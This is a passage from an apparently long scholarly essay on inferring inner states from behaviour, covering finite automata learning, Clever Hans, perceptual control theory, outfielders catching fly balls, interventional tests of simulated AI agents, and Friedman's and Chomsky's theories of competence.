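Other machines need more rounds. Saranakomana's own example has nine settings, which fall into two groups at first and five by the end. Two of the nine respond identically to every series of three inputs and can be separated only by a fourth, so an experimenter who never tried more than three inputs in a row would have counted them as one state. In a machine with *n* settings, any two that can be told apart can be told apart within *n* − 1 inputs.

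*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) proves that the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique, apart from the names of its states. The construction uses only the machine's responses. Two investigators who knew everything a machine would do would therefore arrive at the same states, even if they agreed on nothing about how it worked. They still wouldn't know how many settings it had inside. The second machine does have five, as the engineer says, but the outside observer needs only three to account for its behaviour.

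The states also depend on what the observer counts as an output. If the second machine flashed a lamp at the first coin after every overpayment, an observer who counted the flashes as outputs would need separate states for the two zeros, but one who counted only the drinks would not.

Some systems have infinitely many states even by this definition. Suppose a box has an "open" button, a "close" button, and a lamp that lights whenever the number of closes reaches the number of opens. Seven closes will light the lamp after seven unmatched opens but not after eight, so each number of unmatched opens is a separate state. Similarly, an ideal speaker who can put clauses inside clauses without limit, and finish each one correctly, has infinitely many states. The definition still applies, but the theorist needs a rule that generates the table, since nobody could write it all out.

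### What an experiment can recover

The mathematician Edward F. Moore (not the Moore who criticised mentalism) asked in 1956 what someone could learn about a machine's states only by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. He started with an experimenter who has the machine's table, which contains no redundant states, but doesn't know which state the machine is in.

Such an experimenter can always find out which state the machine is in at the end of the experiment. While several states are still possible, she picks two and tries a series of inputs to which they would respond differently. The result rules out at least one of them. She uses the table to look up which new states the remaining ones would have led to, and repeats the test until only one possibility is left. Moore showed that for a machine with *n* states, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs are always enough if she chooses them as the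 results come in. The coin machine therefore needs at most three coins.

The machine's starting state can be harder to find out than its current one. Someone who inserts a 10 into the coin machine knows immediately that it is now in state 0 if a drink comes out and in state 10 if not. But if a drink came out, the machine might have started in state 5 or state 10. Both lead to state 0, so no later coin can reveal which it was. Inserting two 5s instead would have revealed the starting state. A machine that starts in state 0 gives nothing twice, one that starts in state 5 gives a drink at the second coin, and one that starts in state 10 gives a drink at the first.

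Sometimes there is no better choice. Suppose the slot for 5s jams, and the machine has a refund lever that returns a 10 if the machine is in state 10, returns nothing otherwise, and always resets the machine to 0. The three states still differ from one another. Inserting a 10 distinguishes state 5 from state 0, and pulling the lever distinguishes state 5 from state 10. But an experimenter can't establish that the machine is in state 5. If she inserts a 10, she gets a drink, as she would from state 10, and if she pulls the lever, she gets nothing, as she would from state 0. Either test leaves the machine in state 0, so she can't try the other on the original state.

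A second machine in the same state would solve the problem, because she could insert a 10 into one and pull the lever on the other. Saranakomana calls this a multiple experiment and notes that people usually have only one copy.

The initial state of some machines is impossible to determine, even when they have no redundant states. Calude and colleagues summarise the work that followed Moore's as showing that it is impossible to determine a machine's initial state, but this is too strong as a general statement, since two 5s are enough for the ordinary coin machine. Physicists took an interest because the situation resembles quantum measurement, in which one observation can make another impossible.

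Psychologists have a similar difficulty whenever a test teaches the subject something. A researcher who puts food in a maze to find out whether a rat has learned the layout can't afterwards observe how that rat would have behaved if it had never found food there.

All this assumes that the experimenter has the table. If she doesn't, Moore proved that she can't identify the machine by any finite experiment unless she already knows something about it. Suppose she inserts a thousand coins and every result fits the three-state table. A machine that follows the table for a thousand coins and then gives a free drink with the next would have produced the same results. However many coins she inserts, she can't rule out every machine of this kind.

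The machine with the free drink needs extra states to count the coins, so she can rule it out if she knows that the machine she is testing has at most three states. A table with three states, two coins and two possible outputs has six cells, and each cell can contain any of three next states and either output. That allows (3 × 2)⁶ = 46,656 tables, many of them equivalent, and in principle she could eliminate the wrong ones by experiment. With ten states there are about 10²⁶ tables, although methods that learn a machine by well-chosen queries don't have to check them one at a time.

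Moore's positive result also required that the machine be able to reach any state from any other. Otherwise her first coin might put some states permanently out of reach, and she would never find out how the machine behaves in them.

The limit on the number of states can't come from the experiment. She might get it from the manufacturer, infer it from the size of the box, or just assume that the machine is no more complicated than it has to be.

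### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists used inner states long before anyone defined them mathematically. Tolman proposed in 1932 that variables within the organism come between the stimulus and the behaviour. *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) quotes a former student who recalled Tolman saying in a lecture that stimulus–response theory needed an O, for organism, between the S and the R. Tolman added that the R should be a B, for behaviour, because animals perform acts, not muscle twitches.

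Hull adopted the idea and made it quantitative. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024), he tied each of his variables, such as habit strength and drive, precisely to observable events. He hoped to use them to calculate the probability of each response on each trial.

A variable of this sort can simplify a theory even if it refers to nothing beyond the observations. Suppose a psychologist has three ways to make a rat thirsty: withholding water, feeding it dry food, and injecting it with salt solution. She also has three ways to measure the effect: how much the rat drinks, how often it presses a lever for water, and how much bitter quinine it takes to stop it drinking. She needs nine laws to connect every treatment directly to every measure. If she puts thirst in between, she needs six, three linking the treatments to thirst and three linking thirst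 to the measures. The psychologist Neal Miller made this argument in 1959.

The simpler theory also makes a prediction that the nine separate laws don't. If thirst is a single quantity, two treatments that make a rat drink the same amount must also make it press the lever equally often. In Nerode's terms, the psychologist is claiming that certain histories are equivalent, and an experiment could show that they aren't.

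In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale, who later defended Skinner against Chomsky, and Paul Meehl noted that psychologists were using the same words for two different kinds of thing. They proposed to keep the name "intervening variable" for a term that only summarises relations between observable quantities. The electrical resistance of a wire is an example, if we define it as the voltage across the wire divided by the current through it. Once someone has measured both, there is no further question of whether the resistance exists. A "hypothetical construct", such as the electron, is something a theorist believes to exist. Claims about it go beyond the laws it helps to explain, and MacCorquodale and Meehl called this excess "surplus meaning".

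They didn't object to either kind, but they did object when a theorist introduced a term only as a summary and later treated it, without new evidence, as a thing or process inside the animal. For example, "habit strength" might begin as a number that depends on how many rewarded trials a rat has had, and end up as the strength of a connection in its brain.

Tolman's explanation of maze learning has plenty of surplus meaning. He thought that rats form a cognitive map, which represents where places are in relation to one another. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1946, rats first learned an indirect route to food. The experimenters then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. Ormrod reports that by far the most common choice was an alley that looked like a shortcut to where the food had been. Few rats chose an alley next to the blocked one, which they would have done if they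 had transferred their habit to whatever most resembled the old route.

Someone who thinks rats have maps could have predicted this, but someone who had only sorted the rats' histories by their effects in the old maze could not have, because the new alleys weren't among the inputs. The map might still be the wrong explanation, since a rat that headed for some landmark near the food might take the same alley. Jensen complains that the map explanation usually goes unquestioned in textbooks.

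A state in Nerode's sense is closer to an intervening variable, since its definition refers only to inputs and outputs. But it does more than summarise past observations. A theorist who calls two histories equivalent is making a prediction about every possible continuation, and nobody will ever try more than a few of them. So states can be useful to the theorist despite the theoretician's dilemma, even if the word "state" has no surplus meaning.

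### Theoretical behaviourism

Staddon, the critic of the matching law, has built a form of behaviourism on this idea, which he calls theoretical behaviourism. *Theoretical behaviorism* (Staddon, 2021) describes the approach as growing out of Skinner's and adding the idea of a state to stimulus and response. The state is "conceptual, not physiological", and it defines which responses are available to the organism in a given situation.

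*Operant Behavior*, a chapter of Staddon's textbook on animal learning, defines stimulus, response and internal state in terms of one another. A stimulus is anything that either produces a response or changes the animal's internal state. A response is something that a stimulus and a state jointly determine. An internal state determines which response each stimulus produces and how each stimulus changes the state. The circularity is harmless because the definitions together amount to two tables. One gives the response for each combination of stimulus and state, and the other gives the next state. The table for the coin machine puts both in the same cells.

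By this definition, a stimulus needn't produce an immediate reaction. Staddon imagines a bus passenger facing the window when a blue car pulls up across the street. The passenger may not even glance at it, but when the police ask him the next day whether he saw a car, he says yes. The car changed his state, and the question revealed the change. Two states are enough to explain his answer. But people usually answer the first such question more slowly than later ones, so an experimenter who also times the answers may need a third state, in which the passenger is actively recalling the car. Staddon concludes that the states in a model depend on the questions the experimenter asks.

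Staddon explains what a state is with a thought experiment that applies Nerode's definition to animals. Infinitely many replicas of an animal each receive a different endless series of stimuli. If all the replicas that began with the stimuli *abc*, *acb*, *abb* or *acc* respond identically to whatever comes afterwards, it is natural to say that these four histories put the animal in the same state. Staddon means nothing more than that by "state".

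One of his examples is *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond animal. In 1906 the biologist H. S. Jennings described what happens when a cloud of carmine particles drifts into its feeding current. At first it goes on feeding. Then it bends to one side, and if that doesn't help, it briefly reverses the current to throw the particles off. If they keep coming, it contracts into its tube for about half a minute. When it comes out and meets the carmine again, it contracts at once, skipping the earlier reactions. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it breaks loose and swims away.

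The carmine is the same throughout, so *Stentor*'s state must have changed. Staddon suggests that its reaction might depend on a risk *H* = *tC*, where *t* is the time since the carmine arrived and *C* is its concentration. The animal would then change from one reaction to the next as *H* passed certain thresholds. If so, two minutes in a thin cloud and one minute in a cloud twice as dense are equivalent histories, which an experimenter could test. The rule doesn't include a mechanism for keeping track of *H*, and Staddon describes more than one that might produce the observed sequence of reactions.

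No one has infinitely many replicas or unlimited time. Staddon thinks a real experimenter has only two options, both imperfect. She can give different histories to different animals and assume that the animals started out alike, as Tolman and Honzik did. Or she can give one animal several treatments in turn and assume that it returns to the same state in between. A coin machine returns to state 0 after every drink, but nobody can be sure that a pigeon resets in this way. When the causes of behaviour may lie in the remote past, Staddon writes, no practicable method can guarantee a solution. Experimenters guess at the states and then choose histories that would show whether the guess is wrong.

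His own models of memory show what such a guess can achieve. According to Jost's law, if two memories are equally strong now, the older one will fade more slowly. A single trace whose strength decays as *s* = *s*₀e^(−*kt*) can't explain this, because two memories of equal strength would always lose the same fraction in the next hour, whatever their ages. Herbert Simon pointed out this problem in 1966. Adding together two or more traces that decay at different rates solves it.

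Suppose each memory has a fast part that halves every hour and a slow part that hardly changes in a day. A recent memory might have 8 units of the fast part and 2 of the slow. An old one might have lost its fast part and have 10 units of the slow part left. Both have a strength of 10 now, but an hour later the recent memory is down to about 6 and the old one is still close to 10. A test of present strength wouldn't distinguish them, but they are in different states because their strengths will differ later.

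Staddon (2020) reports in *The Role of Theory in Behavior Analysis* that a model of this kind also accounts for habituation in simple animals, which gradually stop responding to a repeated stimulus. When the stimuli come close together, the animals habituate faster but also recover faster. He and his colleagues used essentially the same model to fit both Hermann Ebbinghaus's classic data on human forgetting and the way pigeons time their meals.

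Other behaviourists have objected to these inner variables. In a review of Staddon's book *The New Behaviorism*, Travis Thompson complained that Staddon's states and memory traces "have no tangible material referents". Staddon replied that they don't need any. In 1808, chemists inferred that atoms exist from the proportions in which elements combine, and atoms were useful to science long before anyone could see them. He mentioned brain-imaging studies whose results resemble several features of his model, but said that the model's value as an explanation didn't depend on them.

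Radical behaviourists also object to the idea of a state, and Staddon finds it hard to see why. Skinner treated stimuli and responses as classes. A rat can press a lever with its left paw or its right, and both count as the same response because they have the same effect. Staddon thinks states group histories into classes in the same way that Skinner's definitions group movements. Skinner also allowed theory in the sense of "a formal representation of the data reduced to a minimal number of terms". Staddon suspects, however, that Skinner would have rejected a memory trace even if the most economical account of the data included one.

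States of this kind avoid Skinner's complaint about thirst, that "make him thirsty" is useless advice without instructions for doing it. Each state is a class of histories, so specifying the state also specifies what would put the animal into it. A behaviourist could still say that the histories alone explain the behaviour and the state is only a name for a group of them. That is true of the coin machine, but without the grouping the observer would have a million separate facts about series of twenty coins and no reason to expect any particular result from the twenty-first coin.

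Staddon's two replies support different claims. If a state is only a class of histories, Thompson's objection doesn't apply, because nobody expects a class to be made of anything. But the comparison with atoms doesn't help in that case, since chemists came to think of atoms as real and turned out to be right. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the reply about classes of histories defends an intervening variable, while the comparison with atoms defends a hypothetical construct. Suppose physiologists searched a pigeon's brain thoroughly and found nothing that decayed at several different rates. Staddon's equations would predict the pigeon's behaviour as well as before, but anyone who had taken the traces to be real would have been wrong.

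## What intervention adds to observation

In 1904, crowds in Berlin gathered to see a horse that answered questions by tapping his hoof. Clever Hans appeared to read, spell, do sums, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was convinced that the horse could think. A commission of 13 experts under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no evidence of trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

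Hans's audiences saw him give many correct answers, but these fitted two explanations equally well. Either Hans worked out the answers, or he somehow got them from his questioners, who nearly always knew them. More performances of the same kind wouldn't have helped anyone decide between the two.

### Testing Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes how he separated the two explanations by asking questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans number cards that no one else could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner had seen the card. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test, so Hans can't just have been tired or stubborn during one of them.

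In the addition tests, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right, but 29 out of 31 when the men repeated each test knowing the answer.

Hans evidently depended on the questioner, but Pfungst still had to find out how. He fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans strained to see round them, so Pfungst separately recorded the tests in which he couldn't be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he certainly couldn't. These figures come from tests that varied what Hans could see, although Horse Journals gives them as the rates when von Osten did and didn't know the answer.

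Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been misleading. In more than a third of them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped over the edge, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted those uncertain tests as ones in which Hans couldn't see, so the horse seemed able to answer without seeing.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did this involuntarily, as did other people for whom Hans performed well.

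The head movements might still have been irrelevant, so Pfungst made them on purpose. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans also sometimes began an extra tap and then drew back his hoof, as if he had just noticed a mistake, and people had taken this for a sign of thought. Pfungst could produce it by giving the signal to stop slightly late.

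Von Osten had done experiments too. He believed that Hans could hear questions people spoke only in their heads, and he tested this by blocking the horse's ears or deflecting the supposed sound. Hans got 95% of those tests wrong. When von Osten left a path for the sound, Hans made no mistakes in 28 tests. These results fitted the theory, but when Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears blocked. Von Osten had changed what the horse could hear, but his own expectations still affected how he moved his head.

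Pfungst concluded that Hans couldn't count, but the tests show only that he didn't count when he answered. Hans got bread and carrots for watching people's heads, so he had little reason to count. Still, the tests removed the only grounds for thinking that he could. They also revealed a competence that nobody had suspected. Hans responded accurately, from as far away as three and a half metres, to movements so small that onlookers missed them.

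A narrow behaviourist can accept this explanation, since it mentions only a stimulus, a response and a reward. Someone who had attributed arithmetic to Hans would have to explain his answers by an external cause instead of an inner state. But interventions can also be evidence for an inner state, as some later examples show.

### Records and queries

Computer scientists have measured how much an observer loses by being unable to intervene. An experimenter who doesn't know how many states a machine has may assume that it is no more complicated than it needs to be. She then has to find the machine with the fewest states that fits her record. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed in 1978 that this problem is NP-hard, according to *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026). This means it is at least as hard as a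 large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays practical as the problems grow, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

The difficulty comes from gaps in the record. Two histories put a machine in the same state if it would respond identically to any later inputs, but a record contains only some of those inputs. For the machine that sells a drink for 15, suppose the record shows that a 10 produces nothing from a new machine but produces a drink after a 5. A new machine and one that has received a 5 must then be in different states. The record also shows that after a 5 and a 10, another 5 produces nothing. That would happen in either state, so the observer could assign this third history to either one.

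With thousands of histories, each such decision restricts the others. Finding the smallest number of groups is like scheduling exams in as few time slots as possible when exams that share a student can't be simultaneous. Dumitru and colleagues describe a proof that turns any such scheduling problem into a record. Each exam becomes an input, and so does each pair of exams that share a student. The input for a pair gets one output after the first exam and the opposite output after the second, so no machine that fits the record can be in the same state after both exams. A timetable with *K* slots exists exactly when a machine with *K* + 1 states fits the record. A fast way to find the smallest machine would therefore solve every such scheduling problem quickly.

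Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard even if the record is a single uninterrupted run of a machine with two inputs and two outputs. Someone who watches one agent from beginning to end and can't restart it has this kind of record. Known methods find the smallest machine quickly if the record happens to contain the sequences that distinguish the machine's states, but a passive observer can't ensure that it does.

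An experimenter who is unsure where the third history belongs can restart the machine, insert a 5 and a 10, and then another 10. If nothing comes out, the history belongs with the new machine. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) restates a result Angluin had published the year before about a learner who can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks how the machine responds to a particular series of inputs. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete table for the machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, a teacher supplies a counterexample, a series of inputs for which the table gives the wrong output. Angluin's method always finds the machine, in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

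*Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) describes a machine with two buttons, *a* and *b*. The machine keeps a count that starts at 0. Each press of *b* raises the count by one, up to a maximum of 2, and each press of *a* lowers it by one, down to a minimum of 0. Pressing *b* always produces the output B. Pressing *a* when the count is 2 produces C, and otherwise it produces A. The learner tries each button at the start, and again after one press of either button. Each button gives the same output every time, so the learner proposes a machine with a single state. The teacher answers with the counterexample *b*, *b*, *a*.

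The learner now knows that the machine is in a special state after two presses of *b*. One press still looks like none, because *a* produces A in both cases. But another *b* leads to the special state after one press and not after none, so the two must lead to different states. The learner adds "*b* then *a*" to the tests it applies to every history, finds three states, and builds the correct table without having to consider every three-state machine.

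In practice, there is usually no teacher who knows the right table. Engineers approximate one by running many tests on the real device and treating any unexpected output as a counterexample. One group built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The four-state model they learned exposed a security flaw that was absent from the three-state model of a newer version. Another group learned models of bank cards, with four to eight states each, using 855 to 1,696 queries per card.

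Engineers can prove a model correct only if they know a limit on the device's number of states. Even then, Vaandrager notes, the number of tests grows quickly. If a device has ten inputs and may have three more states than the model, the tests have to cover all 1,000 sequences of three inputs.

### The combination lock

The counterexamples matter as much as the freedom to experiment. Ron and Rubinfeld (1997), in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time*, explain why with a kind of machine called a combination lock, which gives a positive output only after one particular series of inputs and produces only zeros for every other series.

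Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after a particular sequence of 20 presses following a reset. The lock has only 22 states, but each failed attempt rules out just one combination, so an experimenter may need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 attempts to identify the right one. Angluin shows that letting the experimenter propose complete tables for the machine doesn't help if the only replies are "yes" and "no". If a teacher answers a wrong proposal with a counterexample, one proposal is enough, because the experimenter can propose that the lock never opens and the teacher has to reply with the combination.

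She could also learn the combination by watching the owner open the lock once. So observation can sometimes tell us more than intervention, because an agent may ordinarily encounter situations an experimenter would never think to create. A psychologist who tests a chess master only with positions she has chosen herself might miss abilities she would notice by watching one tournament.

Until it opens, the lock looks exactly like a box that can't open, so it is harder to show that an agent lacks an ability than to show that it has one. One success proves the ability, but even a thousand failures are very weak evidence against it unless the experimenter has reason to think that the agent's abilities are easy to elicit.

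Ron and Rubinfeld show what such a reason might be. A machine's cover time is the number of random inputs needed, from any starting state, to have at least an even chance of visiting every state. If the cover time is small, no state is hard to reach, and they prove that an experimenter can learn the machine efficiently without a teacher and without restarting it. But she has to be given an upper limit on the cover time, since she can't work one out efficiently herself.

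### The test for the controlled variable

So far, the experimenter has changed an input and looked for a change in the output. The control theorist William Powers thought this was often the wrong thing to look for, because many agents act to keep something the same. A driver in a gusty crosswind constantly turns the wheel to keep the car in its lane, so someone who looked for the wind's effect on the car's position would find almost none.

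In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, Powers proposed a test for such cases. The experimenter guesses which quantity the agent is controlling and works out how far a disturbance would move it if the agent did nothing. She then applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves much less than predicted, and the agent's own actions account for the difference, her guess is probably right. She can check it by preventing the agent from perceiving the quantity, which should make the control fail.

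Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end, and the subject holds the other and privately decides to keep the knot above a mark on the table. Whenever the experimenter moves her hand, the subject moves his in the opposite direction. An onlooker might think he is copying her movements in reverse.

Let *e* and *s* be the positions of the experimenter's hand and the subject's, measured along a line from the mark. If each band pulls in proportion to how far it stretches from the knot, with stiffness *k*ₑ for hers and *k*ₛ for his, the knot settles at

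x = (kₑe + kₛs) / (kₑ + kₛ).

To keep the knot at the mark, where x = 0, the subject has to move so that

s = −(kₑ / kₛ) e.

This law accurately connects a stimulus to a response, but its only constants are the stiffnesses of the bands. If the experimenter doubles up her band, the subject has to move his hand twice as far. The law has changed, although he is still doing the same thing. Staddon made a similar complaint about the matching law. He thought the experimental procedure produced much of the regularity that people had attributed to the pigeon.

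The hypothesis that he is keeping the knot above the mark predicts his behaviour with any pair of bands, including ones he has never used. It is a better theory of his competence than the law, and the experimenter can test it without looking inside him. But it attributes a goal to him, and a narrow behaviourist would have to replace that goal with the instructions or rewards that led him to adopt it.

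### Catching a fly ball

Baseball outfielders often have to run a long way to catch a high fly ball. One natural explanation of how they do it is that they predict where the ball will land and run there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder could also get to the right place by controlling how the ball appears to move, without predicting where it will land.

Suppose a ball flies straight towards a fielder, stays in the air for 4 seconds and travels horizontally at 15 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance and rounding gravity to 10 m/s², its height after *t* seconds is 5*t*(4 − *t*) metres, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is 15(4 − *t*) metres. If the fielder is standing at the landing point and looks up at the ball at an angle α, then

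tan α = 5t(4 − t) / 15(4 − t) = t / 3.

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. For fielders who stand still in the wrong place, it doesn't:

| Where the fielder stands | tan α after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 15 m too far back | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 15 m too far forward | 0.50 | 1.33 | ball is directly overhead |

The ball's apparent rise slows down if the fielder is too far back and speeds up if the fielder is too far forward. So a fielder can run forwards when it slows and backwards when it speeds up, and arrive at the landing point together with the ball without knowing where that point is.

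Another proposal, from the 1990s, is that a fielder runs so that the ball appears to travel along a straight line in the visual field. Both rules are alternatives to the idea that the fielder predicts the ball's trajectory. All three lead to catches and to similar running paths, so watching ordinary games doesn't show which one fielders use.

In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren published an experiment designed to distinguish between the three hypotheses. Participants tried to catch virtual balls whose vertical motion the experimenters could alter mid-flight. A fielder who had already predicted the landing point should have kept running towards it, at least until they had time to make a new prediction. A fielder who was keeping the ball's apparent path straight should have changed their sideways movement too, because the vertical change would otherwise have bent the path. A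 fielder who was cancelling the acceleration of tan α should have adjusted only by running forwards or backwards. The results agreed only with the cancellation hypothesis.

Enactivists hold that cognition is largely an agent's active engagement with its surroundings, and many deny that it generally needs inner representations. For them, the fielder is a good example of intelligent behaviour without an inner model, because anyone who keeps looking while running has the visual information needed at each moment.

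Critics have accused enactivists of reviving behaviourism. Alksnis and Reynolds, in *Revaluing the behaviorist ghost in enactivism and embodied cognition*, accept the comparison and consider it an advantage. They defend a holistic behaviourism that studies patterns of behaviour over time in relation to an environment, rather than fixed responses to isolated stimuli. They think enactivism can improve on older behaviourism by describing how organism and environment affect each other. The fielder is a good example, since each step changes how the ball appears, which affects the next step.

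Defenders of inner models have two good replies. The first is that people seem to use a model of gravity in other catching tasks. In a 2001 study by Joseph McIntyre and colleagues, astronauts in orbit caught a ball that moved towards them from above at constant speed. The astronauts began their catching movements too early, as if they expected the ball to accelerate as it would on Earth. A rule that used only the ball's visible motion wouldn't easily explain this.

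The second reply is that a fielder with an inner model might behave like one without. In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated the best way to run for a simulated catcher that had a model of the ball's flight but was uncertain about what it saw. If the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, the best policy matched the simple rules, including cancelling acceleration, but if time was short, the best policy was to predict. Fink, Foo and Warren's results count strongly against the view that fielders make one early prediction and stick to it, but much less against the view that they keep revising it.

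Even if the enactivists are right about the fielder, narrow behaviourism doesn't follow. The fielder can't tell from a single glance whether tan α is accelerating, so their next step must depend on something retained from the last few moments. That is an inner state in the sense of the previous section, although it is far simpler than a model of the ball's trajectory.

### Rewinding an artificial agent

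Experimenters can return a program in a simulation to an earlier state and try something else, which they can't do with a horse or a fielder. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, use this method to test hypotheses about trained agents from the outside. They let an agent act in a small grid world, rewind the simulation, change one thing and let the agent continue. Their explanations, which they call mechanistic, describe the causes of the agent's behaviour in phrases such as "prefers green over red apples", rather than the parts of its neural network.

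Their notation distinguishes observing from intervening. P(*T* = left | *R* = left) is how often an agent turns left in the runs where the reward happens to be on the left. P(*T* = left | do(*R* = left)) is how often it turns left when the experimenter puts the reward there, regardless of anything that usually accompanies it. In one of their mazes, the floor was grass or sand, and the type of floor normally showed which side the reward was on. Two agents each went left in 99.6% of the runs with the reward on the left. When the experimenters placed the reward independently of the floor, one agent still went left 99.6% of the time, but the other only 53.6% of the time. Like Hans, the second agent had been using a cue that people hadn't meant to give it, in this case the floor.

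Another experiment tests whether an agent remembers a cue. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which way the agent must turn at the far end. The agent can see only the tiles immediately around it, so the cue is out of sight when it has to turn. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents on this task, and both nearly always turned the right way. That success alone does not show that both remembered the cue.

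An agent could also do the task without any memory of its own, by walking to the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, then following the wall. Its position would store the information. To test this, the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. One agent crossed back and still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs. The other usually carried on along the wrong wall, and reached the correct end in only 10.7% of runs after one cue and 0.4% after the other cue.

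The first agent's success is evidence of an inner state. After the push, it could be standing at the same wall, with the same view, as an agent that had seen the other cue and walked there undisturbed, yet it went a different way. The push also shows that the second agent's competence depended on nothing moving it off course.

Déletang and colleagues knew in advance that only the first agent had a memory layer in its network, so this was more a check on the method than a discovery. An analyst without that knowledge would have to guess where an agent might be storing information. If the first agent had, for example, marked the floor and used the marks to find its way back, the push alone wouldn't have revealed this, and the analyst would have wrongly concluded that the agent was relying on internal memory.

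## Theories of competence that leave out the mechanism

Fink, Foo and Warren wanted to know which method fielders use to reach a fly ball. Some theories of competence leave out the method. They describe a task and what doing it well requires, and predict that a competent agent will somehow meet those requirements.

In a famous 1953 example, the economist Milton Friedman considered how to predict the shots of an expert billiard player. He thought excellent predictions would come from assuming that the player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, could judge every angle by eye, and could do the calculations instantly. Friedman didn't believe that players do any of this. He wrote that a player asked to explain his shots may say that he "just figures it out".

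Suppose the player's ball is 30 cm from a cushion, and he wants to bounce it off the cushion into another ball, which is 60 cm from the cushion and 90 cm further along the table. A ball without spin leaves the cushion at the same angle at which it arrived, so his ball has to hit the cushion 30 cm along, where the ratio of distance along the cushion to distance from it is the same for both balls (30/30 = 60/60). The hypothesis predicts that an expert will aim very close to that point, whether he finds it by imagining a mirror image of the target behind the cushion, by comparing angles, or by remembering similar shots.

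Friedman trusted the hypothesis because players who couldn't somehow get the same results as the formulas wouldn't be experts. This also limits the hypothesis to experts, because a beginner will miss the point on the cushion and the formulas don't predict by how much or on which side.

Friedman was mainly interested in firms. Economists predict what a firm will do by assuming that it maximises its expected returns as if it knew all its costs and the demand for its products. The owner may set prices out of habit. But firms whose habits happen to be profitable tend to grow, while the others tend to run out of money, so the firms that survive behave roughly as the theory predicts. Friedman did not count the false assumption about the owner's knowledge against the theory. Even if a theory of this kind predicts well, that does not settle whether it explains anything.

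### Grammar as knowledge

Chomsky, who had attacked Skinner's account of language in 1959, also developed a theory that describes what competent speakers can do but not how they do it. Unlike Friedman, he thought his theory was literally true of the speakers.

A generative grammar is a set of explicit rules that produces the sentences of a language and assigns a structure to each. A tiny fragment of one for English might have three rules:

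- A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb such as "died".
- A noun phrase can be "the" and a noun.
- A noun phrase can also be "the", a noun, "that", another noun phrase, and a verb such as "bit" or "chased".

These rules produce "the rat died" and "the rat that the cat bit died". The third rule can apply inside itself, so the rules also produce "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and sentences of unlimited length.

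Most people can't follow that last sentence when they first hear it. This would count against the grammar as a theory of behaviour, but Chomsky (1965) intended it to describe competence, in his sense of the speaker's knowledge of the language, rather than performance. Confused listeners can usually work out with pencil and paper who bit whom, which suggests that they know the rules but can't keep track of so many unfinished clauses in their heads.

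Ordinary speech also breaks the rules of grammar. Chomsky noted that a recording of it contains false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence. A linguist who tried to describe the recording exactly would have to include these as part of English. Chomsky thought linguists should use such data to discover the system of rules that the speaker has mastered, and he called linguistics "mentalistic" because it aims to discover a mental reality underlying behaviour. A review essay in the magazine Inference summarises his subject as what a speaker knows rather than what the speaker says.

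The grammar predicts which strings of words speakers will accept after some thought, and which they will find ambiguous. For example, "flying planes can be dangerous" has two structures, one about piloting planes and the other about planes in flight, and English speakers do find two meanings in it. The grammar does not describe how speakers put a sentence together, in what order, or how long they take. The rules above start from a whole sentence and work down to the words, but we need not assume that speakers do the same.

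Since failures can always be blamed on performance, a critic might wonder whether anything could refute a theory of competence. Blaming performance therefore requires independent evidence. In this case there is some, because "the dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died" has just as many clauses as the difficult sentence but is easy to follow. The difference makes sense if the difficulty comes from holding unfinished clauses in memory, since in the easy sentence the listener can finish with each noun before going on to the next.

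For Chomsky, knowledge of a language is a real state of the speaker, separate from any set of tendencies to behave. A woman under anaesthetic can't say or understand anything in English, but she still knows English. Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, argued that many readers miss this point when they take competence to be an idealised ability, or what a speaker could do with unlimited memory and time. Kirsh agreed that such knowledge is real but doubted that each piece of it corresponds to a rule written in the brain. If he is right, a correct grammar would restrict what the mechanism could be like without describing it.

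### What a process is for

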